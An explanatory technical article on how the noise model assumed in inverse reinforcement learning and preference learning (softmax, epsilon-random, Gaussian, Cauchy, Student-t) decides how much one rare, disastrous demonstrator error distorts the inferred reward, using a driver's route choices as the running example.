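# Rare large mistakes by demonstrators: how the assumed noise distribution shapes the inferred reward

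## Inferring a reward from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. A program, the learner, observes a person or another agent, the demonstrator, and looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each situation by how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program starts with a known reward function and searches for good behaviour. Researchers have applied IRL to robots, models of human and animal learning, and route planning. Closely related methods train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

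Demonstrators make mistakes, so the learner also needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how likely each action is given the reward. Two noise models can lead to similar inferred rewards after a hundred sensible actions, but very different ones if the next action is disastrous.

### A driver choosing routes

Route choice is a real application of this kind of inference. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a team at Google learned rewards from the recorded trips of people using the app's navigation. The driver's state is the road segment they are on, and an action is a turn onto another segment. Every move has a reward of zero or less until the driver arrives. The team knew each segment's predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type, but not how drivers trade these off. Its worldwide model reproduced the driver's exact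 route on about 50% of trips, compared with 43% for the better of two hand-designed rewards. Some of the misses must reflect differences in taste or information, but a learner that assumed every trip was optimal would have difficulty fitting such data.

The reward of the next segment alone is a poor guide to a good turn, since a fast street may end at a closed bridge. What matters is the long-run value of the action, which the literature writes as Q:

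Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state s, s′ is the state that action a leads to, and V(s′) is the most reward the driver can expect to collect from s′ onward. E is the average over any random outcomes. γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. For a short drive γ can be 1. If each minute has a reward of −1 and nothing else matters, a turn onto a ring road that gets the driver home in 10 minutes has a Q of −10, and a turn onto a river road that takes 12 minutes has a Q of −12. An action's value gap is how far its Q falls below that of the best option, so the river road's value gap is 2. Joining a motorway with no exit for miles, which gets the driver home in 40 minutes, has a value gap of 30.

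### Why the learner needs a noise model

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out to extract a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". If the behaviour is optimal, each choice gives the learner an inequality: the chosen action's Q-value is at least as high as that of every alternative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many other kinds of human feedback, such as comparing two trajectories or switching a robot off, also give inequalities when the human is perfectly rational.

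If the learner treats each choice as an inequality that the reward must satisfy, a single mistake can permanently rule out the true reward. Suppose the driver cares only about time and takes the faster ring road on nine evenings, but absent-mindedly takes the river road on the tenth. The first nine trips rule out every reward that favours the river road, and the tenth rules out every reward that favours the ring road, including the true one. The only rewards left are those under which the two roads tie exactly, including the useless reward that is zero everywhere and makes any behaviour optimal.

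A noise model replaces the inequalities with probabilities. For each candidate reward it gives the probability of each action, and the product of these probabilities over all the observed actions is the likelihood of that reward: how probable exactly this behaviour would be if this were what the demonstrator wanted. A maximum-likelihood learner picks the candidate with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the result is the posterior:

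posterior probability of R ∝ likelihood of R × prior probability of R

The driver's reward could be "time", under which the ring road is better by 2, or "scenery", under which the river road is better by 1. In the softmax model below, the driver takes the ring road with probability 0.88 under "time" and 0.27 under "scenery". Each trip on the ring road then multiplies the odds in favour of "time" by about 3.3, and each trip on the river road divides them by about 6. After nine ring-road trips and one river-road trip, a learner that began with even odds holds odds of roughly 7,000 to 1 for "time". The lapse on the tenth evening lowers the odds, but it no longer determines the conclusion.

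A noise model leaves some ambiguity, because many rewards can explain even error-free behaviour. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. It is one reason Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept a whole posterior over rewards instead of a single best one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the behavioural model as a separate difficulty, because the learner needs one but the true relation between people's preferences and their actions is very complex.

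### The noise models

The usual choice is the softmax model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b

When the rationality parameter β is 0, the demonstrator picks at random. As β grows, the choices approach perfect optimality and the formula turns back into the inequalities above. An action with value gap Δ is exp(−βΔ) times as likely as the best action, so each extra unit of Δ divides its relative probability by the same factor. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this likelihood into Bayesian IRL, writing α where most later work has β. They reasoned that a demonstrator who is trying to maximise reward is more likely to take an action the higher its Q. They set aside "epsilon-greedy" agents, which occasionally act at random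 to explore. Softmax has since become a standard assumption. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most IRL algorithms assume perfect optimality, softmax, or causal entropy maximisation, a relative of softmax for sequences of actions.

Because β and Q appear only as a product, doubling every reward has the same effect on choices as doubling β. Choices alone therefore cannot separate the scale of the reward from the demonstrator's rationality. They can still reveal the reward's direction, meaning the trade-offs between features, such as how many minutes a river view is worth.

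The epsilon-random model describes the sort of agent that Ramachandran and Amir excluded. With probability 1 − ε the demonstrator takes the best action, and with probability ε they pick uniformly at random from everything available:

P(a | s, R) = (1 − ε) · [1 if a is the best action, otherwise 0] + ε / k, where k is the number of actions

Economists call this the tremble model, as if the hand shook at the moment of choice. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, trace it to Harless and Camerer (1994). With two roads and ε = 0.1, the driver takes the slower one on 5% of evenings, whether it adds two minutes or thirty. The formula does not include the value gap, so a single choice gives information about which action is best but not about how much better it is.

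Gaussian perturbation, the addition of normally distributed noise, comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. In one of them the noise falls on the action itself. This suits continuous actions such as a steering angle, where the demonstrator intends one angle and executes another. *VILD* (2019), a method for imitating demonstrators of mixed quality, separates the intended action from the executed one in this way and lets the noise differ from one demonstrator to the next. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the density of executing u when the intended action is a is

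p(u | a) ∝ exp(−(u − a)² / 2σ²)

Gaussian noise on the action is equivalent to the softmax model when value falls with the square of the distance from the best action. If Q drops by c(u − a)², softmax gives a density proportional to exp(−βc(u − a)²), which is a normal distribution with variance 1/(2βc). Otherwise the two models differ. For example, drifting half a metre is harmless on a wide road but may be disastrous on a cliff road. Gaussian noise makes the drift equally probable on both roads, while softmax makes it less probable on the cliff road.

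The other version puts the noise on the value of each option. The demonstrator perceives every value with a separate normal error and takes whichever option looks best. For two options i and j with values u(i) and u(j), *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (2018) gives the resulting formula, the probit model:

P(i over j) = Φ((u(i) − u(j)) / (√2 σ))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the √2 appears because the difference of two independent errors has twice the variance of one. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead, which is a skewed bell curve, the same derivation gives softmax. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) uses a probit model to learn rewards from people's choices between pairs of trajectories in tasks such as driving.

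### Comparisons as choices between two options

Many learners never see a demonstration. They show a person two trajectories, or two answers from a chatbot, and record which one the person prefers. As Jeon and colleagues point out, this is still a choice, from a set that happens to contain two options. With A and B as the options and r as the reward, the softmax formula reduces to

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

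This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise results into scores. Chess ratings are similar, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the model to video clips of one to two seconds. They added up the rewards a neural network predicted over each clip and fitted the network to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood.

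Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula to assume a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, with softmax covering the other 90%. If p is the softmax probability of the recorded answer, its probability becomes 0.9p + 0.05. The same formula can describe flipped comparisons, which are recorded preferences that reverse the true one. If each record has a probability f of being flipped, the recorded answer has probability (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), which rearranges to (1 − 2f)p + f. Setting f to 5% gives 0.9p + 0.05, so assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time is equivalent to assuming that each record has a 5% chance of being flipped.

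*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that trains a language model on such comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO puts an implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. This reward is how much more probable the trained model makes an answer than a fixed reference model does, multiplied by a constant. The constant is also written β, but it sets how closely the trained model must stay to the reference and is not the rationality parameter.

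### How many errors, and which ones

A noise model has a level, which is how often the demonstrator makes errors overall, and a shape, which is how the probability of an error depends on the value gap. The parameters β, ε and σ control the level. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a constant c to set the level and a function g to set the shape. The function may be the normal curve of the probit model or the S-curve of Bradley–Terry.

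For a choice between two options, the probability of taking the worse one comes out as follows.

| Value gap | Softmax, β = 1 | Probit, σ = 1 | Epsilon-random, ε = 0.1 | Softmax with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% | 5% | 29% |
| 2 | 12% | 7.9% | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.02% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1.3 trillion | 5% | 5.0% |

The softmax and epsilon-random columns both give 5% at a gap of about 2.9. If every choice had a gap of that size, nobody could tell the two models apart by counting errors. The models differ in how the error rate varies with the gap, which would show only if the gap changed. Adjusting β therefore cannot turn softmax into the epsilon-random model, because a lower β makes small errors more probable as well as large ones.

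Noise is light-tailed if the probability of an error falls fast as the error grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls slowly or not at all. Softmax and probit are both light-tailed. For large gaps Δ, the logarithm of the error probability falls linearly under softmax, roughly as −βΔ, and faster under probit, roughly as −Δ²/4σ². Under the epsilon-random model, the logarithm is constant at log(ε/2), which gives the heaviest possible tail if larger errors are never more likely than smaller ones. The mixture in the last column behaves like softmax for small gaps and like the epsilon-random model for large ones, so its tail is heavy.

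Contamination is a different way to make room for large errors. A contamination model assumes that a fraction of the data comes from another source altogether. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) writes the observed behaviour as

observed = α · expert + (1 − α) · non-expert

with α unknown but above one half. The non-expert part can be anything. The epsilon-random model is the special case in which it is a uniform random choice, and the flip model is the case in which it reports the opposite of the truth. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, describe a less tidy case among taxi drivers. Most of them know the city and drive efficiently, while a few are new and have the road costs wrong, and a few take detours on purpose to run up the fare. A dishonest driver's detours are no random slips, and they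 all lean towards longer routes.

Requiring α to exceed one half determines the sign of the reward. Without this requirement, the labels alone are not enough to tell whether 10% or 90% of them are wrong, because reversing every label and changing the sign of the reward leaves every probability unchanged. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, encounter the same symmetry in their method, which estimates how far to trust each comparison. They break it by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which treats every label as correct.

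## What one disastrous action does to the inferred reward

The driver who took the ring road on nine evenings and the river road on the tenth left a softmax learner with odds of about 7,000 to 1 for "time" over "scenery". Suppose that on the eleventh evening the driver absent-mindedly takes the motorway instead of the ring road. The motorway's value is 30 lower than the ring road's under "time" but, because it has a view of the sea, 1 higher under "scenery".

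With β = 1, softmax gives the motorway a probability of 0.73 if the driver wants scenery, and about 1 in 11 trillion if the driver wants to get home. One motorway choice therefore moves the learner's odds from 7,000 to 1 for "time" to about a billion to 1 against it. It would take eighteen uneventful evenings on the ring road to bring them back to even. If the learner instead assumes softmax for 98% of choices and random picking for the other 2%, its odds for "time" fall only from about 6,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1.

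### The penalty for an error

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each observed action adds a penalty to a candidate reward, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the action's probability under that reward. A maximum-likelihood learner picks the reward with the lowest total penalty. In a choice between two options, the penalty for taking the worse one depends on the gap Δ between their values.

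Under softmax with β = 1, the probability of the error is 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)), so

penalty = log(1 + exp(Δ)) ≈ Δ

The approximation is accurate to within 0.01 at a gap of 5. The result also holds for maximum-entropy IRL, a popular method that models the demonstrator as maximising reward while acting as randomly as possible. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes this method as equivalent to assuming Boltzmann rationality.

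For Gaussian value noise, let the error in the perceived difference between the two options have variance 1. The probability of choosing wrongly is then Φ(−Δ). For large gaps this is close to exp(−Δ²/2) / (Δ√(2π)), which gives

penalty ≈ Δ²/2 + log(Δ√(2π))

The first term soon dominates. Doubling the size of a large error doubles the penalty under softmax and roughly quadruples it under Gaussian noise.

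Koenker and Yoon (2006), in *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, discuss a much more tolerant alternative, Cauchy noise. The Cauchy distribution is a bell curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Koenker and Yoon recommend it for data with a few surprising values, where the model is almost certain of the outcome and turns out to be wrong. They call the logit (two-option softmax) and probit models "rather intolerant" of such cases and the Cauchy model "more forgiving". The probability of an error is 1/2 − arctan(Δ)/π, which approaches 1/(πΔ), so

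penalty ≈ log(πΔ)

An error ten times as large adds only log 10, or 2.3, to this penalty.

The last case is softmax mixed with epsilon-random choice. The probability of an error is (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(Δ)) + ε/2, which never falls below ε/2, so the penalty never exceeds log(2/ε). With ε = 0.02 the limit is 4.6, and the candidate reward's penalty is practically the same for an error with a gap of 1,000 as for one with a gap of 10.

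### From penalty to influence

The slope of the penalty determines how much an error moves the estimate. Statisticians measure this effect with the influence function, the rate at which the estimate changes as the fraction of outliers in the data grows from zero. For maximum likelihood, Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022), in *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach*, give this rate as the derivative of the outlier's log probability divided by the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the estimate. The Fisher information does not depend on the outlier, so the slopes below show how influence changes with the size of the error.

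| Noise | Penalty for large Δ | Penalty at Δ = 10 | Influence on the gap for large Δ | Influence at Δ = 2 | Influence at Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | Δ | 10.0 | 1 (constant) | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | Δ²/2 | 53.2 | Δ (growing) | 2.37 | 10.1 |
| Cauchy | log(πΔ) | 3.5 | 1/Δ (slowly vanishing) | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Softmax with epsilon-random choice, ε = 0.02 | log(2/ε) | 4.6 | 98 exp(−Δ) (vanishing) | 0.81 | 0.004 |

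In the mixture, an error's influence rises with the gap, peaks at 0.82 when the gap is about 2.3, and then falls. The learner treats small errors as likely misjudgements, so they have almost as much influence as under plain softmax, and treats large ones as likely random picks. Under the pure epsilon-random model, each choice indicates only which option is better. With ε = 0.02 and two options, one choice multiplies the odds that the chosen option is better by 99.

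The constant influence in the softmax row carries over to language models. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that under the DPO loss, the influence of a flipped comparison tends to a non-zero constant as the model's disagreement with the label grows. The paper also proposes a redescending loss, under which that influence returns to zero.

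Allowing for wrong labels in the learner's objective does not always help. Conservative DPO replaces the penalty for each label with a weighted average, giving weight 1 − c to the penalty for the recorded label and weight c to the penalty for its reverse. When the model assigns the recorded label a very low probability, the first penalty is about Δ and the second about 0, so the average is about (1 − c)Δ and still grows without limit. A likelihood with flip rate c instead averages the two probabilities before taking the logarithm, so the probability is at least c and the penalty is at most log(1/c). Robust DPO corrects the average so that it is right in expectation when c is the true flip rate, but this raises the limiting influence to (1 − c)/(1 − 2c), which is more than 1.

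Simulations by Luo and colleagues show the practical difference. They flipped comparisons only where the true gap was at least 3.5, at rates of 5% and 10%, and measured the angle between the true and inferred reward directions. Plain logistic fitting, which is DPO in this setting, was off by 0.150 radians and robust DPO by 0.147. The likelihood with a flip rate was off by 0.093, close to the 0.078 of a fit to the correct labels. When they flipped comparisons at random regardless of the gap, at rates of 10% to 40%, the likelihood with a flip rate hardly reduced the error (0.374 against 0.383). The simulations favour this likelihood somewhat, since Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data, which a real learner may not have.

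Some developers deliberately give strong preferences more influence. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than another, and multiplied the softmax penalty by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. This "scaled" loss reached 92.7% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary loss. It also gives a mistaken "much better" three times the weight of a mistaken "slightly better". Wang and colleagues had removed many such mistakes beforehand by keeping only the three most similar annotations for each pair of answers and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points. This raised agreement between annotators (weighted Cohen's kappa) from 0.489 to 0.843. The result is therefore good evidence for scaling on cleaned data, but not on raw data.

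### A hazard of unknown cost

Suppose drivers pass the turning to a flooded road 1,000 times and take it once. β is already known from other trips to be 1 per minute, and the learner must infer how much worse the flooded road is than the alternative, in minutes. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the gap at which the model's error probability equals the observed rate of 1 in 1,000, if such a gap exists.

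Suppose a demonstrator takes the disastrous action once in 1,000 choices. Under softmax, the inferred reward gap Δ between the better action and the disastrous one satisfies 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)) = 1/1,000, so Δ = ln 999 = 6.9. Gaussian value noise of variance 1 gives 3.09, the value a standard normal variable exceeds once in 1,000 draws. Cauchy noise gives 318, about 100 times the Gaussian estimate from the same record.

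A route planner that maximised the softmax learner's reward would drive into the flood to save seven minutes. This is due entirely to the single error. If all 1,000 drivers had avoided the flood, the likelihood would have kept rising with Δ, and only the prior would have limited the estimate. With the error, the likelihood of a gap of 20 is about 180,000 times lower than that of a gap of 6.9.

More data on the same hazard raise the estimate very slowly. If drivers take the turning at a rate p, softmax puts the gap at

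Δ = log((1 − p) / p) / β

Under softmax, the logarithm of the error rate therefore limits how high a cost the learner can infer for a catastrophe. At one error in a million the limit is 13.8 minutes, and at one in a billion it is 20.7. For the learner to infer a cost of 1,000 minutes, people would have to make the mistake less than once in 10^434 opportunities. Yet with the same β, they would take a road that is one minute slower 27% of the time. The limit would be right if people really became more careful at this rate as the stakes rose, because their carelessness about the flood would then show that they did not much mind it. But if the driver made the mistake because they were looking at the radio, the limit is little evidence of how much they mind floods.

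With an epsilon-random part and ε = 0.02, the probability of an error is at least 0.01, however large the gap Δ. That is ten times the observed rate of 1 in 1,000, so the likelihood keeps rising with Δ, and the error sets no upper limit on it. The data still rule out small gaps, since a gap of 5 has less than 1/400 the likelihood of a very large one. But a gap of 10 has 96% of the likelihood of a gap of 100, so within that range the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

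If drivers picked at random 2% of the time, we would expect about ten of the 1,000 to end up in the flood, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 1 in 2,000. The record is therefore evidence against ε = 0.02, at least for this hazard. With ε = 0.001, the floor is 0.0005, softmax errors have to account for the other 0.0005, and the estimated gap is about 7.6. The gap rises to 9.9 at ε = 0.0019 and becomes infinite at ε = 0.002. All these combinations predict exactly one error in 1,000, so we can't tell them apart from this hazard's record alone. The learner has to get ε from another source, and a tiny change in it can raise the estimated gap from seven minutes to any larger number.

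### Known costs and an unknown β

Now suppose the learner knows the value gaps and has to estimate β. The driver made 200 choices in which one road was better by 1, and took the worse road 24 times (12%). Softmax fits this rate exactly with β = ln(176/24) = 1.99.

The driver then makes one more error, with a gap of 10. At β = 1.99 its probability is about 1 in 450 million. The penalty for it is close to 10β, so its slope with respect to β is 10. The maximum-likelihood condition sets the sum of all the slopes to zero:

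176 − 200 · σ(β) − 10 = 0, where σ(β) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

This gives σ(β) = 0.83 and β = 1.59. The learner would have inferred the same β without the disaster if the driver had made 34 small errors in 200 choices instead of 24, so the one large error changes β as much as ten small ones. Even under the new β, the disaster has a probability of only about 1 in 8 million. The model also fits the 200 ordinary choices less well, because it now predicts a 17% error rate where the driver's was 12%. Vision researchers know of the same effect from single lapses on easy trials.

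With ε = 0.02 in the mixture, β is 2.07 both before and after the extra error. The next table gives the rate of small errors that each fitted model predicts. The driver's actual rate is 12% throughout.

| Noise | Before the disaster | After one error at gap 10 | After one error at gap 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12% | 17% | 49.7% |
| Gaussian | 12% | 29% | 49.8% |
| Cauchy | 12% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
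| Softmax with epsilon-random choice, ε = 0.02 | 12% | 12% | 12% |

At a gap of 100, one action outweighs the other 200. The softmax learner's β falls to 0.011, which means it models the driver as choosing more or less at random. This is an instance of a general result. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that severe outliers drive the logistic regression estimate to zero and never to infinity. Ordinary labelling errors also push the estimate toward zero. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularization* (2021) proves that standard logistic regression underestimates the slope when there is one explanatory variable and the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label.

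A disastrous action affects the estimate of β differently from the estimate of a single gap. Under softmax the penalty is about βΔ. Its slope with respect to Δ is β, which is constant, but its slope with respect to β is Δ, which grows with the size of the disaster. Under Cauchy noise the penalty is log(πβΔ). Its slope with respect to Δ is 1/Δ, which shrinks as the disaster grows, but its slope with respect to β is 1/β however large the gap is, which is why the Cauchy row moves a little and then stops.

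Momozaki and Nakagawa derive the same pattern for regression with ordered categories, of which a two-option choice is the simplest case. Their models have thresholds, which shift every gap by the same amount, and slopes, which multiply the gaps as β does. Under normal noise, an outlier's influence on both is unbounded. Under logistic noise, its influence is bounded on thresholds but unbounded on slopes. Under a very heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, its influence on slopes levels off at a constant. They also prove that no choice of noise distribution in these models makes an outlier's influence on slopes redescend to zero under maximum likelihood. This result does not apply to the epsilon mixture, because its error probability stops at a floor instead of falling to zero as it does under any ordinary noise distribution.

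### How the damage spreads

Learners usually share one β across all of a person's choices, so a disaster on the motorway also changes the value they infer for a river view. Suppose the same driver chooses between two roads that take equally long, one with a river view, and takes the road without the view 20% of the time. Under softmax, the view is worth ln 4 / β, which is 0.70 minutes before the disaster. After an error with a gap of 10, it is worth 0.87 minutes, an increase of 26%, and every other preference that the learner infers from choice frequencies grows by the same 26%. After an error with a gap of 100, the learner values the view at about two hours, even though the driver still takes the road without the view 20% of the time.

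A lower β also weakens later evidence. If two candidate rewards rank two roads in opposite orders, each with a gap of 1, every observed choice between the roads multiplies the odds between the two rewards by exp(β). This factor falls from 7.3 to 4.9 after the error with a gap of 10, so the learner needs more observations to reach the same confidence, even on questions unrelated to motorways.

Many learners absorb β into the feature weights instead of fitting it separately. The outlier then pulls on each weight in proportion to how much the two options differed in that feature. A motorway error where the options differ only in time lowers the weight on time and barely changes the weight on scenery, provided the two features are unrelated in the rest of the data. This changes the trade-off between them, so the outlier distorts the direction of the reward as well as its scale.

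How much this matters in practice depends on how heavy-tailed the noise in real choices is. Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2020), in *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors*, point out that the logistic distribution has only slightly heavier tails than the normal, which leaves both standard models, logit and probit, vulnerable to aberrant choices, misreporting and wrongly coded answers. They instead use Student-t noise, whose degrees of freedom, ν, control how heavy the tails are. The distribution is Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the normal as ν grows. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) describes the corresponding two-option model, known as robit, as more robust to flipped labels than either logit or probit.

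Krueger and colleagues fitted models to 9,658 trips on which Londoners had chosen between walking, cycling, public transport and driving. Replacing normal noise with Student-t noise added one parameter, ν, estimated at 2.2, and raised the log-likelihood by almost 200 points. The Student-t model also predicted 1,000 trips by other people slightly better. The estimated trade-offs changed much less than in the example above. The estimated value of an hour saved inside a vehicle rose from £19 to £22, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Heavy tails in such data do not come only from mistakes, because a choice also looks aberrant when the analyst lacks information that the traveller had.

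Assuming heavier tails can make a learner less accurate when the real noise is close to normal. In simulations with 500 choices, Koenker and Yoon compared the predicted probabilities with the true ones. When the noise was Cauchy, the probit model was off by 6.5 percentage points on average and the Cauchy model by 1.6. When the noise was Student-t with ν = 6, which is close to normal, probit was off by 1.3 points and Cauchy by 3.3. A learner could estimate ν instead of assuming it, but they suggest at least 500 choices as a rough minimum for telling these models apart, so a learner with 50 demonstrations would have to assume how heavy the tails are.

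### Continuous actions

Continuous actions such as steering angles have no fixed list of options, and the learner can measure how far each action lies from the others. For example, it might have to estimate the angle a driver intended from ten steering actions, nine very close to 0 and one at 10, in units of the normal spread.

Gaussian noise on the action gives the penalty r²/2, where r is the distance between the observed and the intended angle. The influence is r, and the best estimate is the mean, 1.0, although none of the ten actions was near 1.0. If the learner estimates the spread too, it gets a standard deviation of about 3, which puts the outlier only three standard deviations from the mean. No observation out of ten can lie further out than that, because an extreme value shifts the mean and also increases the standard deviation. As with β, the outlier leads the learner to infer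 that the driver is generally erratic.

The Huber loss keeps the squared penalty up to a threshold k and continues it as a straight line:

penalty = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 otherwise

An action's influence grows until it reaches k and then stays constant, much as it does on a single gap under softmax. With k = 1, the outlier pulls the estimate with force 1, and the nine ordinary actions pull it back with a force of 9 times the estimate. These forces balance when the estimate is 1/9, or about 0.11.

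Student-t noise gives the penalty ((ν + 1)/2) · log(1 + r²/ν), and the influence is

(ν + 1) r / (ν + r²)

Under Student-t noise, the influence of an action with residual r rises until r = √ν and then falls towards zero, roughly as (ν + 1)/r. Krueger and colleagues interpret Student-t noise as normal noise whose variance differs at random from one observation to the next. An action far from the rest probably had a large variance, so the learner gives it little weight. With ν = 3, the weight is (ν + 1)/(ν + r²), which is 1.33 for an ordinary action and 0.04 for the one at 10. The resulting estimate is 0.03.

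| Position of the tenth action | Gaussian | Huber, k = 1 | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

Student-t noise redescends here, although it does not for a shared β in two-option choices. A steering angle shows the learner how large the error was, whereas a two-option choice shows only that the error was larger than the gap. Multiplying the gaps by a smaller β always makes such an error more probable.

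With the Student-t penalty, the estimate can depend on where the learner starts its search. If six actions are at 0 and four are at 10, the penalty has two low points, one near each group, because each group has little influence when the estimate is near the other. A learner that starts near 10 will stay there, even though the fit near 0 is better. The Gaussian and Huber penalties each have only one low point, so the starting position does not matter.

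The Huber and Student-t losses, like plain Gaussian noise, don't account for how much reward an action lost. Even if a swerve of 1 is fatal on a cliff road, the Student-t learner gives it three-quarters of the weight of an ordinary action.

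## The view that errors become rarer as they become costlier

A softmax or Gaussian learner treats one disastrous action as strong evidence about the reward. This is the right inference if people are less likely to make an error the worse it is. There is good reason to expect this of some errors, and a softmax learner can also infer a usable reward when the demonstrator does not follow softmax.

### Where softmax comes from

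Many mistakes are misjudgements. A driver could easily misjudge the traffic by two minutes and take the river road instead of the ring road, but would have to misjudge it by thirty minutes to take the motorway. Random-utility models describe this process by adding noise to the value of each option. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) traces the version with normal errors to Thurstone (1927) and the version with Gumbel errors to Luce (1959).

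A Gumbel error with scale 1/β stays below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). If option i looks worth x, it wins when every other option looks worth less than x. Multiplying the probabilities of those events by the density of i's own perceived value, and integrating over x, gives

P(i) = ∫ β exp(−β(x − u(i))) · exp(−S exp(−βx)) dx = exp(βu(i)) / S, where S = Σ exp(βu(j)) over all options j

The case for assuming normally distributed errors rests on the central limit theorem. The error in an estimated travel time, for example, is the sum of many small misjudgements about lights, queues and parking, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. However, the theorem is a poor guide to the far tails of the distribution, where disastrous errors lie, even though it is a good guide to the middle.

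Luce's choice axiom leads to softmax without any assumption about errors. It requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. If every option has some chance of being chosen, each must then have a positive weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight. If the odds also depend only on the difference in value, the weights must be exponential in value, because only an exponential turns differences into ratios. The epsilon-random model violates the axiom. With ε = 0.1, the odds of the ring road against the river road are 19 to 1 when those are the only two roads and 28 to 1 when the motorway is open too. A well-known weakness of the axiom is that it treats duplicates as separate options. If the city builds an identical second river road, softmax doubles the odds that the driver goes by the river.

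In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues justified this view without making any claim about psychology. In the summary given by Lee, Choi and Oh (2018) in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, the learner takes the demonstrator's average features, such as minutes per trip, and looks for the most uniform behaviour with the same averages. For a single choice, this means maximising the entropy −Σ p(a) log p(a) while holding the average of the features f(a) fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p(a) = θ·f(a) + constant, so p(a) is proportional to exp(θ·f(a)). The multipliers θ, which enforce the match, serve as the reward weights.

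One large mistake can produce the same average as many small ones. This is a weakness of the maximum-entropy argument, which is attractive because it assumes nothing beyond the averages. Suppose a driver takes the ring road on 99 evenings and the motorway on one, so that the average trip is 0.3 minutes longer than necessary. If time is the only feature, the maximum-entropy model reproduces this average by predicting the river road, which the driver never took, on 15% of evenings. It gives the motorway a probability of about 1 in 230 billion.

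### What graded errors reveal

If people make an error less often when it would lose them more, an observer can infer the size of the value gap from the error rate. That size matters whenever a decision involves risk. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability, so the risk is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10. Someone who compares the outcomes without error prefers the prize to 0 and 0 to −10 whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, so even unlimited comparisons would not show whether to take the risk. With softmax errors and β = 0.1, the person picks the prize over 0 in 71% of comparisons if it is worth 9 and in 75% if it is worth 11, a difference that several hundred comparisons could detect. Errors at a constant rate would not help, because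 they would be equally common in both cases.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit for demonstrators who are still learning the task. If the observer assumes only that the demonstrator's average performance approaches the best possible, it can infer the preferred action in each state but nothing general about the other actions. If the observer assumes softmax instead, the error in the inferred reward can be bounded, and the bound depends on how often the demonstrator visited each state. The paper acknowledges that a perfect softmax demonstrator would have to know the value of every action exactly.

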